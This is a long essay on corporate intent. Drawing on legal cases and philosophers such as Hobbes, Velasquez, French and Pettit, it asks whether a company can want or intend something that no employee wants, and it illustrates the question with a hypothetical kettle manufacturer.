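# Corporate Intent and Individual Intent: Can a Company Want Something That No Employee Wants?

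## What it means to say that a company wants something

Corporate intent is the aim that people ascribe to a company, as distinct from the aims of its owners, managers and employees. The idea arises in court, because many offences that require proof of intent or knowledge apply to companies as well as people. It also arises in ordinary speech, as when someone says of a manufacturer that "the company wanted to hide the defect". Often the speaker means that a senior manager wanted to hide it. The remark is harder to explain if investigators could question every employee and find nobody who did.

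Whether the remark could still be true depends partly on what kind of claim it is. It may be a claim about language, in which case the issue is whether speakers mean it as shorthand for something about the managers, as a figure of speech, or as a literal description. It may be a claim that a company with its own goal exists in addition to the managers, engineers and clerks. Or it may be a claim about legal liability, in which case the issue is whether a court should find that the company meets a legal rule's intent requirement.

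Answering the question on one reading does not settle it on the others. In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), a Privy Council appeal from New Zealand, Lord Hoffmann held that a company had known a certain fact, but also wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only rules about whose acts count as the company's. In *Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations* (2023), James Edelman, a judge of the High Court of Australia, doubts that this is always right. He points out that people speak of Parliament's purpose in passing a privacy law, and thinks they can be right even if no member who voted for the bill had read it. On this view, talk of corporate purposes is not a legal fiction, though it would be a fiction to imagine a company's intentions as identical to a human being's.

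The reading about existence has another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) sets out two widely accepted claims that seem to contradict each other. The first is that a group's intention is more than a sum of individual intentions. For example, two strangers who each plan to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow do not plan to visit it together. The second is that the individuals taking part have the intention, and that every intention an individual has is that individual's own. If a company wanted something that no employee wanted, no individual would have that intention, which would conflict with the second claim.

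### The company as a separate person

A corporation is an organisation that courts treat as a person in its own right. Its two key features, according to Black (2016) in *Development of Corporations law*, are legal separation from its shareholders and limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not normally owe the company's debts. Lawyers associate legal separation with the 1897 English case *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*. Under that principle, as *The Mythology of Salomon's Case* describes it, a registered company has its own rights and liabilities, like any other independent person.

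If "the company" were only a collective name for its owners or staff, saying that it wanted something none of them wanted would be a contradiction. Treating the company as a separate legal person removes that contradiction but does not show where its wants could come from. *The Body Corporate* (Diamantis, 2020) quotes a mid-nineteenth-century passage in which the Missouri Supreme Court observed that a bank has no tongue, no hands and "no mind, heart or soul" for malice to set in motion. Courts of that period could largely avoid the problem because they held that a corporation could do nothing outside the purposes in its charter, and no charter included crime among those purposes.

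Modern legislators have mostly abandoned that way of avoiding the problem. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* counts a corporation as a "person" where relevant, but it also defines an "act" as a bodily movement, so a company can act only through human beings.

### Intent, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

The same Code contains the best-known ranking of guilty states of mind. The Code is not itself law, but many legislatures have adopted all or part of it, according to Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer*. The ranking is easiest to understand when the defendant is one person. Suppose a sole trader makes electric kettles, some with a switch that fails to turn them off. The trader ships them, and a house burns down.

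| State of mind | Test | The kettle trader |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, or intent | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Ships the kettles in order to start a fire |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants only the money, but is aware that a fire is practically certain |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Has seen switches stick, and ships anyway |
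| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | Never tests the switches, as a reasonable maker would |

The two lower states also require a gross departure from what a law-abiding or reasonable person would have done. Proving a higher state satisfies a rule that requires a lower one, so a trader who wanted the fire cannot escape a charge of recklessness by saying so.

Intent is always intent to do or bring about something in particular. A trader who throws away complaint letters so that shops will keep ordering intends to conceal the complaints, but may be only reckless about fires. Some legal terms are also broader than they sound. Under the Code, a person who acts knowingly normally counts as acting "wilfully", so a conviction for a wilful offence does not necessarily mean that anyone aimed at the harm. Everyday English is similarly loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's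 *Intention* (2009) describes a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man employed to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. One might say that he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, though he neither intends nor desires their harm. In what follows, intent means aiming at something, so the man at the pump has knowledge without intent.

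The legal tests for purpose, knowledge and recklessness all refer to consciousness or awareness. Negligence requires neither, because it is judged by comparing what someone did and noticed with what a reasonable person would have done and noticed. Negligence can therefore be applied to a company with little difficulty, while purpose is the hardest of the four to apply.

### Feeling, goal and plan

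Wanting, like guilt, is not uniform. Someone who wants tea will typically put the kettle on, feel an urge for tea, and enjoy the thought of it, and philosophers disagree about which of these makes the state a desire. According to pleasure-based theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) surveys, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. If these theories are right, a company wanted to hide its defect only if the company itself could feel pleasure or displeasure about whether the defect was hidden.

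Action-based theories, which are more widely held, define wanting without reference to feeling. They start from Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". A tendency to produce a result is not enough, since a person who tends to stutter may not want to stutter. These theories therefore usually say that someone wants a thing if they are disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account of this kind as characterising desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action. For a kettle company, the test would be whether it adjusts its conduct to keep a defect hidden. If complaints move from letters to a website and the company changes how it handles them so that the defect stays hidden, concealment looks like a goal. If the defect stays hidden only because nobody reads the post, it does not.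 A company with wants of this kind would also need something that can serve as its beliefs.

A settled plan, or intention, involves more than desire. Michael Bratman, the philosopher most closely associated with this account, argues that even a person's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because it need not commit the person to act. People keep their intentions without constantly reconsidering them, work out how to carry them out, and try to make them consistent with one another. This helps them coordinate their own actions over time and coordinate with other people.

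Companies have many things that look like plans in this sense. For example, a board decides to keep the switch problem quiet until the new model is on sale, and for months the press office, the warehouse and the lawyers arrange their work around that decision. Even if they dislike the decision, it is still a plan, just as a person can intend to do a duty they would rather avoid. It is still an open question whether the plan belongs to the company or only to the people who follow it.

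### Attribution and vicarious liability

Courts usually use attribution without first settling the philosophical question. Leow's *Attribution and Agency* introduces attribution with a definition by the judge Lord Walker, who describes it as legal reasoning that treats the conduct or state of mind of one or more human beings as that of a company. On the usual view, which Mackie states in *Corporate Groups Common Officers and the Relevance of Capacity*, a company can be deemed to have acted or known something only where a rule provides for it.

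Lord Hoffmann sorted the rules by source. Some come from the company's constitution and from company law, such as the rule that a majority vote of shareholders to appoint a director counts as the company's decision. Others are the ordinary rules of agency, which also apply to human employers. If neither kind would make a statute apply to companies as the legislature intended, judges devise a special rule by asking whose knowledge or act should count as the company's for the purpose of that statute.

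In the Meridian case, the Privy Council needed a special rule to decide what a company knew. Two investment managers at Meridian, a Hong Kong company, used funds it managed in a scheme to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company. A New Zealand statute required any investor who knew it had a substantial holding to give notice. Meridian's board and managing director knew nothing of the share purchase, and the company gave no notice. The Privy Council held that the chief investment officer's knowledge counted as Meridian's because he had acquired the shares with the company's authority. A company can therefore know something in law that its board does not, though in this case someone at Meridian did know.

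In vicarious liability, by contrast, the employee commits the wrong, and the employer answers for it without having done or intended anything itself. Edelman considers it a basic mistake to confuse this with attribution, which treats the employee's act as the employer's own. He uses the English case of *Broom v Morgan* to show how they can differ. Mr and Mrs Broom managed a pub for its owner, Mrs Morgan. Mr Broom carelessly left a trap door open, and his wife fell through it. The law then barred a wife from suing her husband in tort, so Mrs Morgan argued that he had no liability for which she could answer, but she lost. One later explanation is that the court had attributed the husband's *act* to his employer, whatever his own liability. Another is that the employer did answer for the husband's wrong but could not rely on his personal immunity. The highest courts of Australia and England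 have since described vicarious liability as liability for the employee's wrong, and Edelman concludes that a claimant can use either attribution or vicarious liability.

Suppose a manager at the kettle company lies to customers about the switch. By attribution, the company lied and meant to deceive. By vicarious liability, the manager committed a fraud and the company must pay for it. American courts do not clearly separate the two. Under respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), they use one test to decide both whether the company acted and what its mental state was. Diamantis criticises this because acts link a person to a harm, while mental states show whether the person was to blame for it.

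Neither route works if nobody at the company meant to deceive anyone, because there is then no intent to attribute and no intentional wrong to answer for. Edelman raises the possibility of a more direct route, in which a company's own systems could show an intention that no individual had, but calls it controversial and gives no firm answer. The answer depends largely on what attribution is. Leow argues that attribution identifies what the company itself has done as a group agent, through people who exercise its powers. If attribution were mere pretence, she objects, a court could just as easily attribute an employee's wedding to the company, which no one thinks sensible.

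### Four ways in which nobody wants the result

"No employee wanted it" can describe very different situations.

Three directors of a kettle company agree to ship a batch only if its fault is rare, harmless and cheap to repair, and they vote on each point separately. Each director doubts a different point, so every point passes by two votes to one and the company ships the kettles, although all three directors think it shouldn't.

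The legal philosopher John Finnis, whom Edelman quotes, imagines a similar case in which a team's players all secretly hope to lose, though the purpose of the team's play is still to win. The team's purpose comes from the game and the directors' result from a voting rule, but in both cases the group's aim differs from what every member privately wants. The members do take part knowingly, so one could argue that they accepted the outcome even if they did not want it.

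A technician knows that the kettle's switch fails at high altitude, and a sales clerk knows that the next order is for a mountain hotel. The two have never spoken, so nobody puts these facts together, and the company ships the kettles to the hotel.

Combining what the two people know shows, at most, that the company knew its kettles would fail. It doesn't show that the company wanted them to fail, because neither person had that aim. Edelman takes seriously the possibility that somebody separated the two departments so that no one would ever know enough to be at fault. That would change the case, but it would also mean that at least one person wanted the ignorance.

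A routine can outlive its purpose. Years ago, a manager who feared lawsuits set up the complaints system to close any message containing the word "fire" before an engineer could see it. The manager has left and nobody remembers the reason, but the system still closes those messages.

In this case, the conduct serves concealment, which someone once wanted. Blunden (2007), in *Can an organisation have an intention?*, remarks that people act out their predecessors' purposes all the time, as drivers do on roads that others demanded and built. He says that rules and machines have no intentions of their own but pass on those of human beings. He also gives an example of the reverse, in which the British Labour Party's constitution committed it to common ownership of industry until 1995, long after the party had stopped acting on the clause. If a written aim that nobody pursues is poor evidence of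 what an organisation wants, conduct whose purpose nobody still intends may be no better.

The company changes to a thinner carton to save on freight, and jolting on the road loosens the switch in one kettle in a thousand. The loose switches are a by-product. Nobody chose them, no policy called for them, and the company would change the carton back if anyone noticed.

This may not be a case of intent. Each of the other three situations includes something that could count as the company's state of mind, such as a decision, a body of information, or a routine built to hide something. The loose switches have a cause but no aim, and the company's readiness to stop them counts against calling them a goal. Foreseeing the result would raise the company's fault to recklessness or knowledge, but it would not mean that the company wanted the result. Blunden says the same of a strike that bankrupts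 an employer. If no striker meant to ruin the firm, the strike did not intend that outcome, even if it was inevitable. People may still hold a company responsible for a by-product, but they need a ground other than intent. They have strong reasons to look for one after a disaster that nobody is shown to have wanted, such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal.

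## The view that only people have intentions

Individualists hold that only human beings have intentions. On their view, someone who says that a company wanted to hide a defect is describing its people indirectly, using a figure of speech, or reporting how the law classifies the case. Individualists can accept that companies exist and that suing them is often sensible, but they deny that a company has a mind that could hold aims of its own.

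The view is attractive because investigators who search a company find people, documents, machines and money, and only the people are uncontroversially capable of intending something. If the investigators can explain everything the company did by what those people intended and which rules they followed, they have no reason to add an intention belonging to the company. Individualists have tried in several ways to show that such explanations are always available.

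### Hobbes on authorised representatives

Hobbes made an early attempt in *Leviathan* (1651), where he wanted to explain how a crowd could act as a single state. He defines a person as someone whose words or actions count either as his own or as representing those of another man or thing. He calls someone who speaks for himself a natural person, and someone who speaks for another, as an actor speaks for a character, an artificial person.

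For Hobbes, a crowd becomes one person when each member authorises the same representative. Authority here means the right to do an act, and Hobbes calls the members who grant it "authors" of whatever the representative does in their name. Mansell (2022), in *Hobbes on corporate authority*, emphasises that the unity comes from the representative, so the members' minds do not have to merge first. If ten merchants appoint an agent to buy a ship, the agent forms the plan to buy it, and the plan counts as theirs because they agreed in advance to treat the agent's actions as their own.

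The group therefore borrows its will from its representative. In Hobbes's account of the state, part of which appears in the seminar handout *Authorization*, the members agree to submit their wills and judgments to those of the representative. Hobbes calls the result "a real unity of them all", and scholars disagree about whether he thought that groups as such could act. Even if he did, the willing and judging take place in the representative's mind.

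Hobbes applied the same idea to business. Mansell explains that when merchants form a company, every member sits in the assembly that represents it, and the state restricts what that assembly may do. The majority's vote counts as the voice of all. *Who speaks for the corporation?* extends this to modern shareholders, arguing that they form a single corporate person by authorising a representative assembly and are ultimately responsible for whatever is done in the company's name. But Hobbes required the consent of every member individually, and it is doubtful that someone who owns a few shares through a pension fund and has never heard of the company has given it.

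Hobbes also discussed things that cannot authorise anybody. An overseer may act in the name of a bridge, but the bridge cannot appoint the overseer, so the authority has to come from the bridge's owners or governors. An individualist can therefore compare a company either to the ten merchants or to the bridge, and in both comparisons the intention has to come from a person rather than the company. Hobbes's account explains whose aim counts as the company's when the representative has one, but it does not help when the representative never aimed at the result.

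### Velasquez on minds and bodies

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez gave individualism one of its best-known modern arguments. Velasquez (1983), in *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, starts from the idea that moral responsibility for an act belongs to whoever the act "originates" in. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An act originates in an agent who formed the intention or plan to bring it about, possibly with other people's help, and who carried out that plan by moving a body under the agent's own direct control.
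2. A company, considered apart from its members, has no mind in which to form an intention and no body that it controls directly.
3. Corporate acts therefore originate in the people who make up the company, and those people, rather than the company, are morally responsible for them.

Direct control is the control people have over their own arms. A manager who tells a clerk to shred complaint letters does not directly control the clerk's hands, but can share responsibility for the shredding because the manager directly controlled the mouth that gave the order. The company has no mouth of its own with which to give an order. If someone replies that it speaks through the manager, Velasquez can answer that the manager's mind formed the plan and the manager's body carried it out, so the company originated nothing.

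Velasquez partly acknowledges the argument's limits. The argument sets aside acts brought about through negligence or omission, so it does not cover the kettle company's thin carton, which loosened switches without anyone noticing. Opponents who think that a company acts through its employees' bodies can also reject the first step, saying that the requirement of direct bodily control assumes what is in dispute. They can make a similar reply to the claim about minds. If a plan is whatever settles and coordinates conduct over time, which is roughly Bratman's view, then a board's plan might qualify even though the company has no brain. The argument is most convincing against someone who thinks that a company's intention would have to be the same kind of mental state as a human being's.

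Velasquez had political worries too, and described belief in corporate moral responsibility as a "dangerous organicism". If people come to see the company as a person and its members as mere parts, they may feel entitled to sacrifice the members for the company. This danger may be a good reason to hope that companies have no minds, but it isn't evidence that they have none. Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that even respected scholarship on corporate moral agency fails to separate truth from ideology, and the same complaint would apply to an individualist who relied on the danger of organicism.

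Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, grant for the sake of argument that companies have beliefs and intentions, but still deny that anyone should blame a company for a particular act. They argue that if some of the members who brought about the act are themselves to blame, the company has an excuse, because its intention came from them and the company could not refuse it, much as a person could not refuse an intention that a neuroscientist had planted in their brain.

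Now suppose that none of those members is to blame. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a Mafia boss who plans to kill a rival at a wedding. The boss wants to do it personally, so he gives no orders. Before he can act, the toddler in his arms mistakes a real gun for a toy, fires it, and kills the rival. The boss wanted the death, but he did not murder anyone, because his intention did not cause it. In the same way, a company that wanted a result is not responsible for it merely because its blameless employees caused it. Anyone who holds the company responsible must explain how its intention led the employees to act. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that an order from the company does not explain this, because the people who receive the order are also the people who give it.

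The toddler case shows that a matching intention is not enough. The remark about orders seems weaker than it looks, or at least needs more support, because people often bind themselves in one role by what they decided in another. A member of parliament who votes for a speed limit has to obey it when driving home. The comparison with the neuroscientist is imperfect too, since the neuroscientist interferes with a person from outside, while the members make up the company. In any case, this second argument is about blame and assumes that companies have intentions, so it can't be a reason to think they have none.

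### Ludwig on roles and proxies

An individualist also has to explain why talk about a company differs so much from talk about its staff. A company can keep its name, debts and contracts for a century while every employee is replaced. It could have hired different people and still been the same company. It can own a factory that no employee owns and enter a contract that most of its employees know nothing about. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?*, the philosopher of action Kirk Ludwig (2017) describes how such facts encourage people to credit the company with goals and beliefs that do not belong to the "successive waves of people" who fill its posts. He offers a "deflationary" account, which aims to make sense of the same talk without adding a corporate mind.

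The account begins with status functions, which are functions that a thing has only because people collectively accept that it has them. A banknote can pay a debt because people treat it as money, and it does not have to do anything to keep that status. A referee's status also depends on acceptance, but it takes effect through the referee's intentional actions, such as awarding a penalty. Ludwig calls positions like the referee's status roles, and includes posts in an organisation, such as director or treasurer, among them.

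This helps to explain how a company outlasts its staff. The roles and the rules connecting them can stay in place while different people fill the roles. For example, a rule that "the referee" decides when a match ends can remain in force for a hundred years, but nobody concludes that a single referee has existed all that time in addition to the people who have done the job.

Ludwig uses the idea of a proxy agent to explain how one person's act can count as a group's act. When a spokesman reads out a statement, the group has announced something, although everyone else in it kept quiet. Ludwig argues that the others contributed by accepting the arrangement under which the spokesman's words count as the group's announcement. This fills a gap in Hobbes's account by basing the authority on an arrangement that people maintain and can spread over many roles, rather than on a single act of consent.

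Suppose the kettle company declares a dividend of ten pence a share. The finance director checks that there are enough profits to pay it lawfully. The chair puts a resolution to the board, the directors raise their hands, and the company secretary writes down the result. A press officer announces the dividend. A registrar works out who held shares on the chosen date, and someone in the accounts department approves the payments. If the law or the company's constitution also requires the shareholders to approve the dividend, they raise their hands too.

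None of these people declared the dividend alone. A director's raised hand counts as a vote only at a properly called meeting. The directors don't need a common motive, only an intention to pass the resolution. One may want to please the pension funds, another to discourage a takeover, and a third to end the meeting. Someone who knew the rules, and what each person did and why, could fully explain how the dividend came about. The statement that the company intended to pay it would be true in some sense, but that person would learn nothing new from it.

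The example favours individualism, since the directors did intend the company to pay. It also concerns an act, and the account fits acts better than wants. Company law has detailed rules about what counts as declaring a dividend, but outside the special rules that courts devise for particular statutes, it has no comparable rule about what counts as the company *wanting* to keep its investors happy.

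### Rönnegard on choice, and whether "duty" changes its meaning

The philosopher David Rönnegard also rejects corporate moral agency. He is mainly answering people who think of the company as a principal and its employees as agents, as when a client instructs a broker to buy shares, except that the company's instructions come from its structure and policies. Rönnegard replies that a moral agent must be able to choose its own actions, and he follows Harry Frankfurt in taking this to require desires about one's own desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. A policy can give employees a reason to act, but they decide whether to act on it. Employees who follow the manual without thinking can still choose, but have neglected to use that ability. The policy may be unethical, but it makes no sense to hold it responsible.

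Rönnegard also considers the reply that some ends, such as murder, are not legitimate for a company and so could never be its own. He thinks this counts against corporate agency, since a moral agent has to be able to choose any end, including a terrible one.

These conditions are demanding, and they are a better test of whether something can be blamed than of whether it can want something. A dog can want its dinner without having any view about whether it ought to. Even if Rönnegard is right that companies are not moral agents, they might still have aims in the simpler way that a dog does.

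Rönnegard's remarks about language bear more directly on whether companies want things. In the early nineteenth century, when lawyers still regarded the shareholders as forming the corporation, people referred to a corporation as "they". People switched to "it" as the law came to treat the corporation as completely distinct from its shareholders. Rönnegard cautiously suggests that the public may have copied this legal usage when blaming companies. If so, when people say "it wanted to hide the defect", their wording is poor evidence that they have recognised the company as an agent.

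Words can also change meaning when applied to institutions. In *How Should We Interpret Institutional Duty-Claims?*, Lammer-Heindel (2013) examines the claim that BP had a moral duty to compensate people after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Saying that John Doe has a duty to compensate accident victims implies that he has access to reasons for doing so and can act on them. If "duty" means the same when applied to BP, then either BP can grasp reasons and act on them, or every claim that an institution has a duty is false. If it means something else, the claim about BP is similar to the claim about Doe only in its wording.

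Lammer-Heindel thinks that nobody has shown that institutions can grasp reasons, and prefers to say that "duty" means something different when applied to them. On this view, "BP has a duty to pay" means that it would be good if BP paid. We can make the same kind of claim about things without minds, for example that it would be good if a water heater worked.

The translation avoids the problem but seems to lose part of what people mean. A water heater that breaks down has not wronged anybody, whereas someone who says that BP has a duty to pay usually means that BP will wrong the victims if it doesn't. An individualist could restore some of this meaning by adding that BP's directors have duties to see that the company pays. "Intends" needs a different translation, because a statement about what a company intends is not a statement about what would be good. But the general suspicion still applies,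 because the shared grammar of "the company intended to deceive" and "the manager intended to deceive" does not prove that the two sentences mean the same kind of thing.

### What an individualist can say when nobody wanted the result

In the dividend example, the directors wanted the company to do what it did. The harder examples are those in which the kettle company ships or conceals something that no current employee wants it to. An individualist can reply that "the company wanted it" is false, is shorthand for facts about individuals, or states a legal status. Some of these replies work better than others, depending on the example.

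In the case of the thin carton, the claim that the company had an intention is plainly false, because there was no aim to attribute to anyone. The same is true of the kettles sent to the mountain hotel, however a court treats the facts that the technician and the clerk separately knew.

People may find this hard to accept after someone has been hurt, and some philosophers argue that holding the company responsible makes up a shortfall in responsibility when no individual is to blame. Caulfield and Laufer call this way of arguing "topsy-turvy". Bhargava and Velasquez regard the idea of a shortfall as confused, because a bad event does not create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody must receive. In their example, investigators blame BP for a spill because no individual seems blameworthy, and then discover that a foreign government's mole caused it. The investigators would have to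 withdraw the blame, although they had learned little new about BP itself. I think this is right about intent. The lack of a guilty employee is not evidence that the company is guilty, though there may be other grounds for holding it responsible.

If every statement about a company's intentions is false, then "the company intended to pay a dividend" is as false as "the company intended to invade France", and an individualist needs another way to explain why the first is better. One option is to treat talk of corporate intentions as fiction. The first statement can then be true within the fiction and the second false, just as it is true in the stories that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street and false that he lived in Paris. But it is hard to see how a fiction could justify blame. If a court only pretends that a company meant to deceive its customers, it needs a further reason to fine the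 company.

Treating the company's intention as shorthand for its members' intentions works better when the directors vote. All three think that the company should not ship the kettles, but they vote under a rule that they accept, and one of them presumably signs the shipping order. Each may intend to carry out the result while regretting it. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that a group can give an order that was no member's first preference, but point out that the order still comes from the members' input. A whole can have a feature that its parts lack without having a mind. In an example from the philosopher David Cooper, a diner can like a stew while disliking every ingredient.

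This view has difficulty explaining the company's reasons. In three votes, the board decided that the fault is rare, harmless and cheap to repair, but no director believes all three claims. So "the company shipped the kettles because it thought the fault was rare, harmless and cheap to repair" has to be shorthand for a statement about the three votes, the majority rule and everyone's willingness to follow it, rather than about what the directors think. Customers who know nothing about the votes can understand the short sentence, so they are unlikely to mean the longer one. The longer one might still describe the facts that make the short one true, which is probably all that an individualist needs. Defenders of group minds have concentrated on the further question of whether the voting rule gives the company a view of its own.

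The shorthand is different for the complaints system that closes messages about fire, because the manager who wanted to hide the complaints has left. Velasquez could compare the manager to someone who plants a time bomb, since the manager made the plan and carried it out, and the effects came later. "The company wants to hide complaints about fires" would then be a misleading way of saying that a former manager wanted to hide them.

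This fits less well with another of Bhargava and Velasquez's claims, that if all the members of a racist group gave up their racist beliefs, the group would stop behaving in a racist way because its members would begin to remove its racist policies. The kettle company's staff have no wish to conceal anything, yet the messages still disappear. People remove a policy only if they notice what it does. Even so, the example only weakly supports the idea that the company has an aim of its own. If a customer writes "flames" where the system looks for "fire", the message gets through and nobody corrects the system. Concealment would look more like a present goal if employees kept adding words to the list without knowing what it was for, and the comparison with a time bomb would be much less convincing.

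The remaining reply treats corporate intent as a legal status, like being bankrupt or being resident in Delaware. A company has an intention if it meets the conditions set out in a rule. This is close to Lord Hoffmann's remark that there are only rules about whose acts count as the company's. The legal philosopher Felix Cohen anticipated the reply in the 1930s, when he mocked judges for asking where a corporation was, as if it had a physical location, when they had to decide whether someone could sue it in a particular state. Cohen called such reasoning "transcendental nonsense", and *Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?* (Hasnas, 2010) uses the phrase to criticize talk of corporations' moral responsibility.

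The legal reply can account for what judges do in any of the kettle examples, provided that there is a suitable rule. This reliance on rules is also its weakness, because a legislature could provide that a company intends every result of its packaging decisions. It would then be true in law that the kettle company intended the loose switches, but nobody would think worse of the company for that intention, as they would of a manager who had loosened the switches on purpose.

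## Intentions produced by a company's decision procedures

Individualists can easily explain a company's intention to pay a dividend, because the directors who vote for the dividend intend the company to pay it. Their opponents look for cases in which a company's rules determine what it will try to do, but the people applying the rules want something else. They argue that a company can form an intention by following its own decision procedure, even if nobody in it would have chosen the result.

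### French's decision structure

The philosopher Peter French made an influential argument of this kind in 1979. The lecture slides *Corporate Moral Agency* quote his conclusion that corporations, which are persons in law, are also "full-fledged moral persons". French believed a company is accountable for an event only if it acted intentionally, so he first had to explain how a company could act intentionally.

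French's explanation relies on what he calls a Corporate Internal Decision Structure, or CID structure. It consists of an organisation chart, which sets out posts and levels of authority, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Some of these recognition rules concern procedure, such as a requirement that a certain committee vote. Others concern policy, because he thinks a company's decision must also carry out its established general policy, which may differ from the image it shows the public. The slides compare the chart to the different pieces in chess, and the recognition rules to the moves each piece may make.

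French's example is Gulf Oil, where three executives have to decide whether the company will join a world uranium cartel. Junior executives have sent them many papers, including factual reports, legal opinions and financial forecasts. The papers have passed through several departments, which dilutes any private motives their writers had. The three executives then vote to join. Because the organisation chart assigns them this decision and the company's rules recognise their vote, we can describe the same event either as three people voting yes or as Gulf deciding to join the cartel.

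Both descriptions are true, but the executives and the company can have different reasons. One executive might vote yes hoping for promotion, and another to avoid an argument. French says that if joining the cartel carries out Gulf's policy, Gulf acted for its own reasons, from "a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief". So the company may have joined for a reason that motivated none of the people who voted.

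This does not show that a company can have an *aim* that nobody in it has. Whatever their motives, the three executives presumably intended Gulf to join the cartel. Ludwig, who explains corporate acts by the roles that people accept, could agree with both descriptions of the vote and still deny that any mind was involved besides the executives' own.

### Danley's objections

The philosopher John Danley replied to French and defended the traditional view that companies cannot intend anything. According to a companion set of slides, also titled *Corporate Moral Agency*, one of his objections is that under French's account a company could never break the law. A company's charter normally authorises only lawful business. If the charter is part of the decision structure, and that structure determines which acts are the company's, then no unlawful act is the company's. If the uranium cartel were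 illegal, the three executives would have joined it as individuals. Nineteenth-century courts reached much the same result when they held that a corporation could not act outside its charter.

A defender of French can answer by separating rules about who decides from rules about what they should decide. Gulf's structure gives the three executives authority to decide whether Gulf joins a cartel, so if they choose to join an illegal one, Gulf has chosen to join it. Similarly, someone who breaks an oath never to gamble still places the bet. French would have to adjust his account to use this answer, because his test requires a decision to agree with company policy. He could say that the relevant policy is the one the company follows in practice, such as earning more from uranium, rather than the one in its charter.

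Another of Danley's objections applies to that answer. Official charts often do not show how people in a company really make decisions. Danley argues that if French redraws the chart to match what they do, it can no longer serve as a standard for telling the company's acts from other people's. But a standard can be based on practice and still allow for mistakes. Linguists work out a language's grammar from how people speak, yet speakers still make grammatical mistakes. Suppose a board has for years approved every contract that the sales director had already agreed with a customer. The director's agreement is then, in effect, how the company decides, but a single secret deal with the director's cousin would not be a company decision. Some cases in between will be unclear, as with most useful distinctions.

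Danley also accuses French of changing the meaning of "intend" while claiming to use it in the ordinary way. If fitting a policy is enough for an intention, he says, then plants, animals and machines such as a chess computer may have intentions too. The case of animals is easy to accept, because they can aim at things. Some philosophers also accept the case of the chess computer, arguing that treating it as wanting to win is the best way to predict its moves.

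Even so, the objection somewhat weakens French's account. French calls a policy a desire, but that does not make it function as one. People who learn that a plan will not get them what they want tend to change the plan, and French's structure does not guarantee that a company will do anything similar. Danley thinks a company is more like a machine, and would direct our concern at the people who design and operate it. The comparison is natural when the machine does what its operators want, but less obviously helpful when they all want it to do something else.

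### The pay sacrifice

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes a group in that position, building on a puzzle that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if their negligence caused the harm and they owed the victim a duty of care. One judge accepts only the first point, another accepts only the second, and a third accepts both. The court then finds each point proved by two votes to one, but it also finds the defendant not liable by two votes to one.

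Pettit applies the puzzle to a small company owned by its three workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would be effective and the loss of pay would be bearable. Their opinions are as follows.

| Question | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
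| Is the danger serious? | Yes | No | Yes | 2–1 for yes |
| Would the measure be effective? | No | Yes | Yes | 2–1 for yes |
| Is the loss of pay bearable? | Yes | Yes | No | 2–1 for yes |
| Should they make the sacrifice? | No | No | No | 3–0 for no |

Each worker's opinions are consistent, and each has a good reason to vote no. A thinks the measure would not work, B sees no serious danger, and C cannot afford to lose the money.

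In a conclusion-based procedure, the workers would vote directly on the sacrifice and reject it by three votes to none. In a premise-based procedure, they would vote on each of the three reasons, and the decision would follow logically from the results. Each reason would pass by two votes to one, and together the three reasons require the sacrifice. The company would therefore give up the pay rise, although all three of its members think it shouldn't. The kettle directors who ship a faulty batch against their own judgment are in the same position.

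This result requires at least three reasons. If more than half of the voters accept one reason and more than half accept another, at least one voter must accept both, which is why one of the three judges thought the defendant liable. With three reasons, each can have a majority without any voter accepting all three.

The pattern can also occur when any one of several reasons is sufficient. Suppose a court must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each ground for it. So most members of a group can support an act even when no single reason for it has majority support.

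Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group risks contradicting itself if it follows its members' views on every question, but to stay consistent it may have to adopt a view that most or even all of them reject. The workers could also stay consistent by accepting the vote against the sacrifice and giving up one of the three reasons, but they would then overrule a majority on that reason, and the votes don't determine which reason to give up.

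### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps the workers only need a better voting rule. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved in 2002 that the difficulty goes deeper. Their impossibility theorem concerns groups that must answer logically connected questions. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, sets out its four conditions, which in plain words are:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of opinions, as long as each member answers every question and does so consistently.
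- **Collective rationality:** the group also answers every question, and its answers are consistent.
- **Anonymity:** everyone's opinions have equal weight.
- **Systematicity:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and it does so in the same way for every question.

No rule can satisfy all four.

The workers' case illustrates why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of yes votes matters, and the same number must give the same answer on every question. Suppose two yeses out of three make the group's answer yes. The group then accepts all three reasons, so to be consistent it must accept the sacrifice, which received no votes. Zero yeses must therefore also make the answer yes. A unanimous yes must then make the answer no, because when everyone accepts a claim, nobody accepts its opposite, so the group accepts the opposite and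 must reject the claim. If the workers all agreed that the danger is serious, the measure useless and the loss unbearable, the group would deny that the danger is serious but still make the sacrifice, which is inconsistent.

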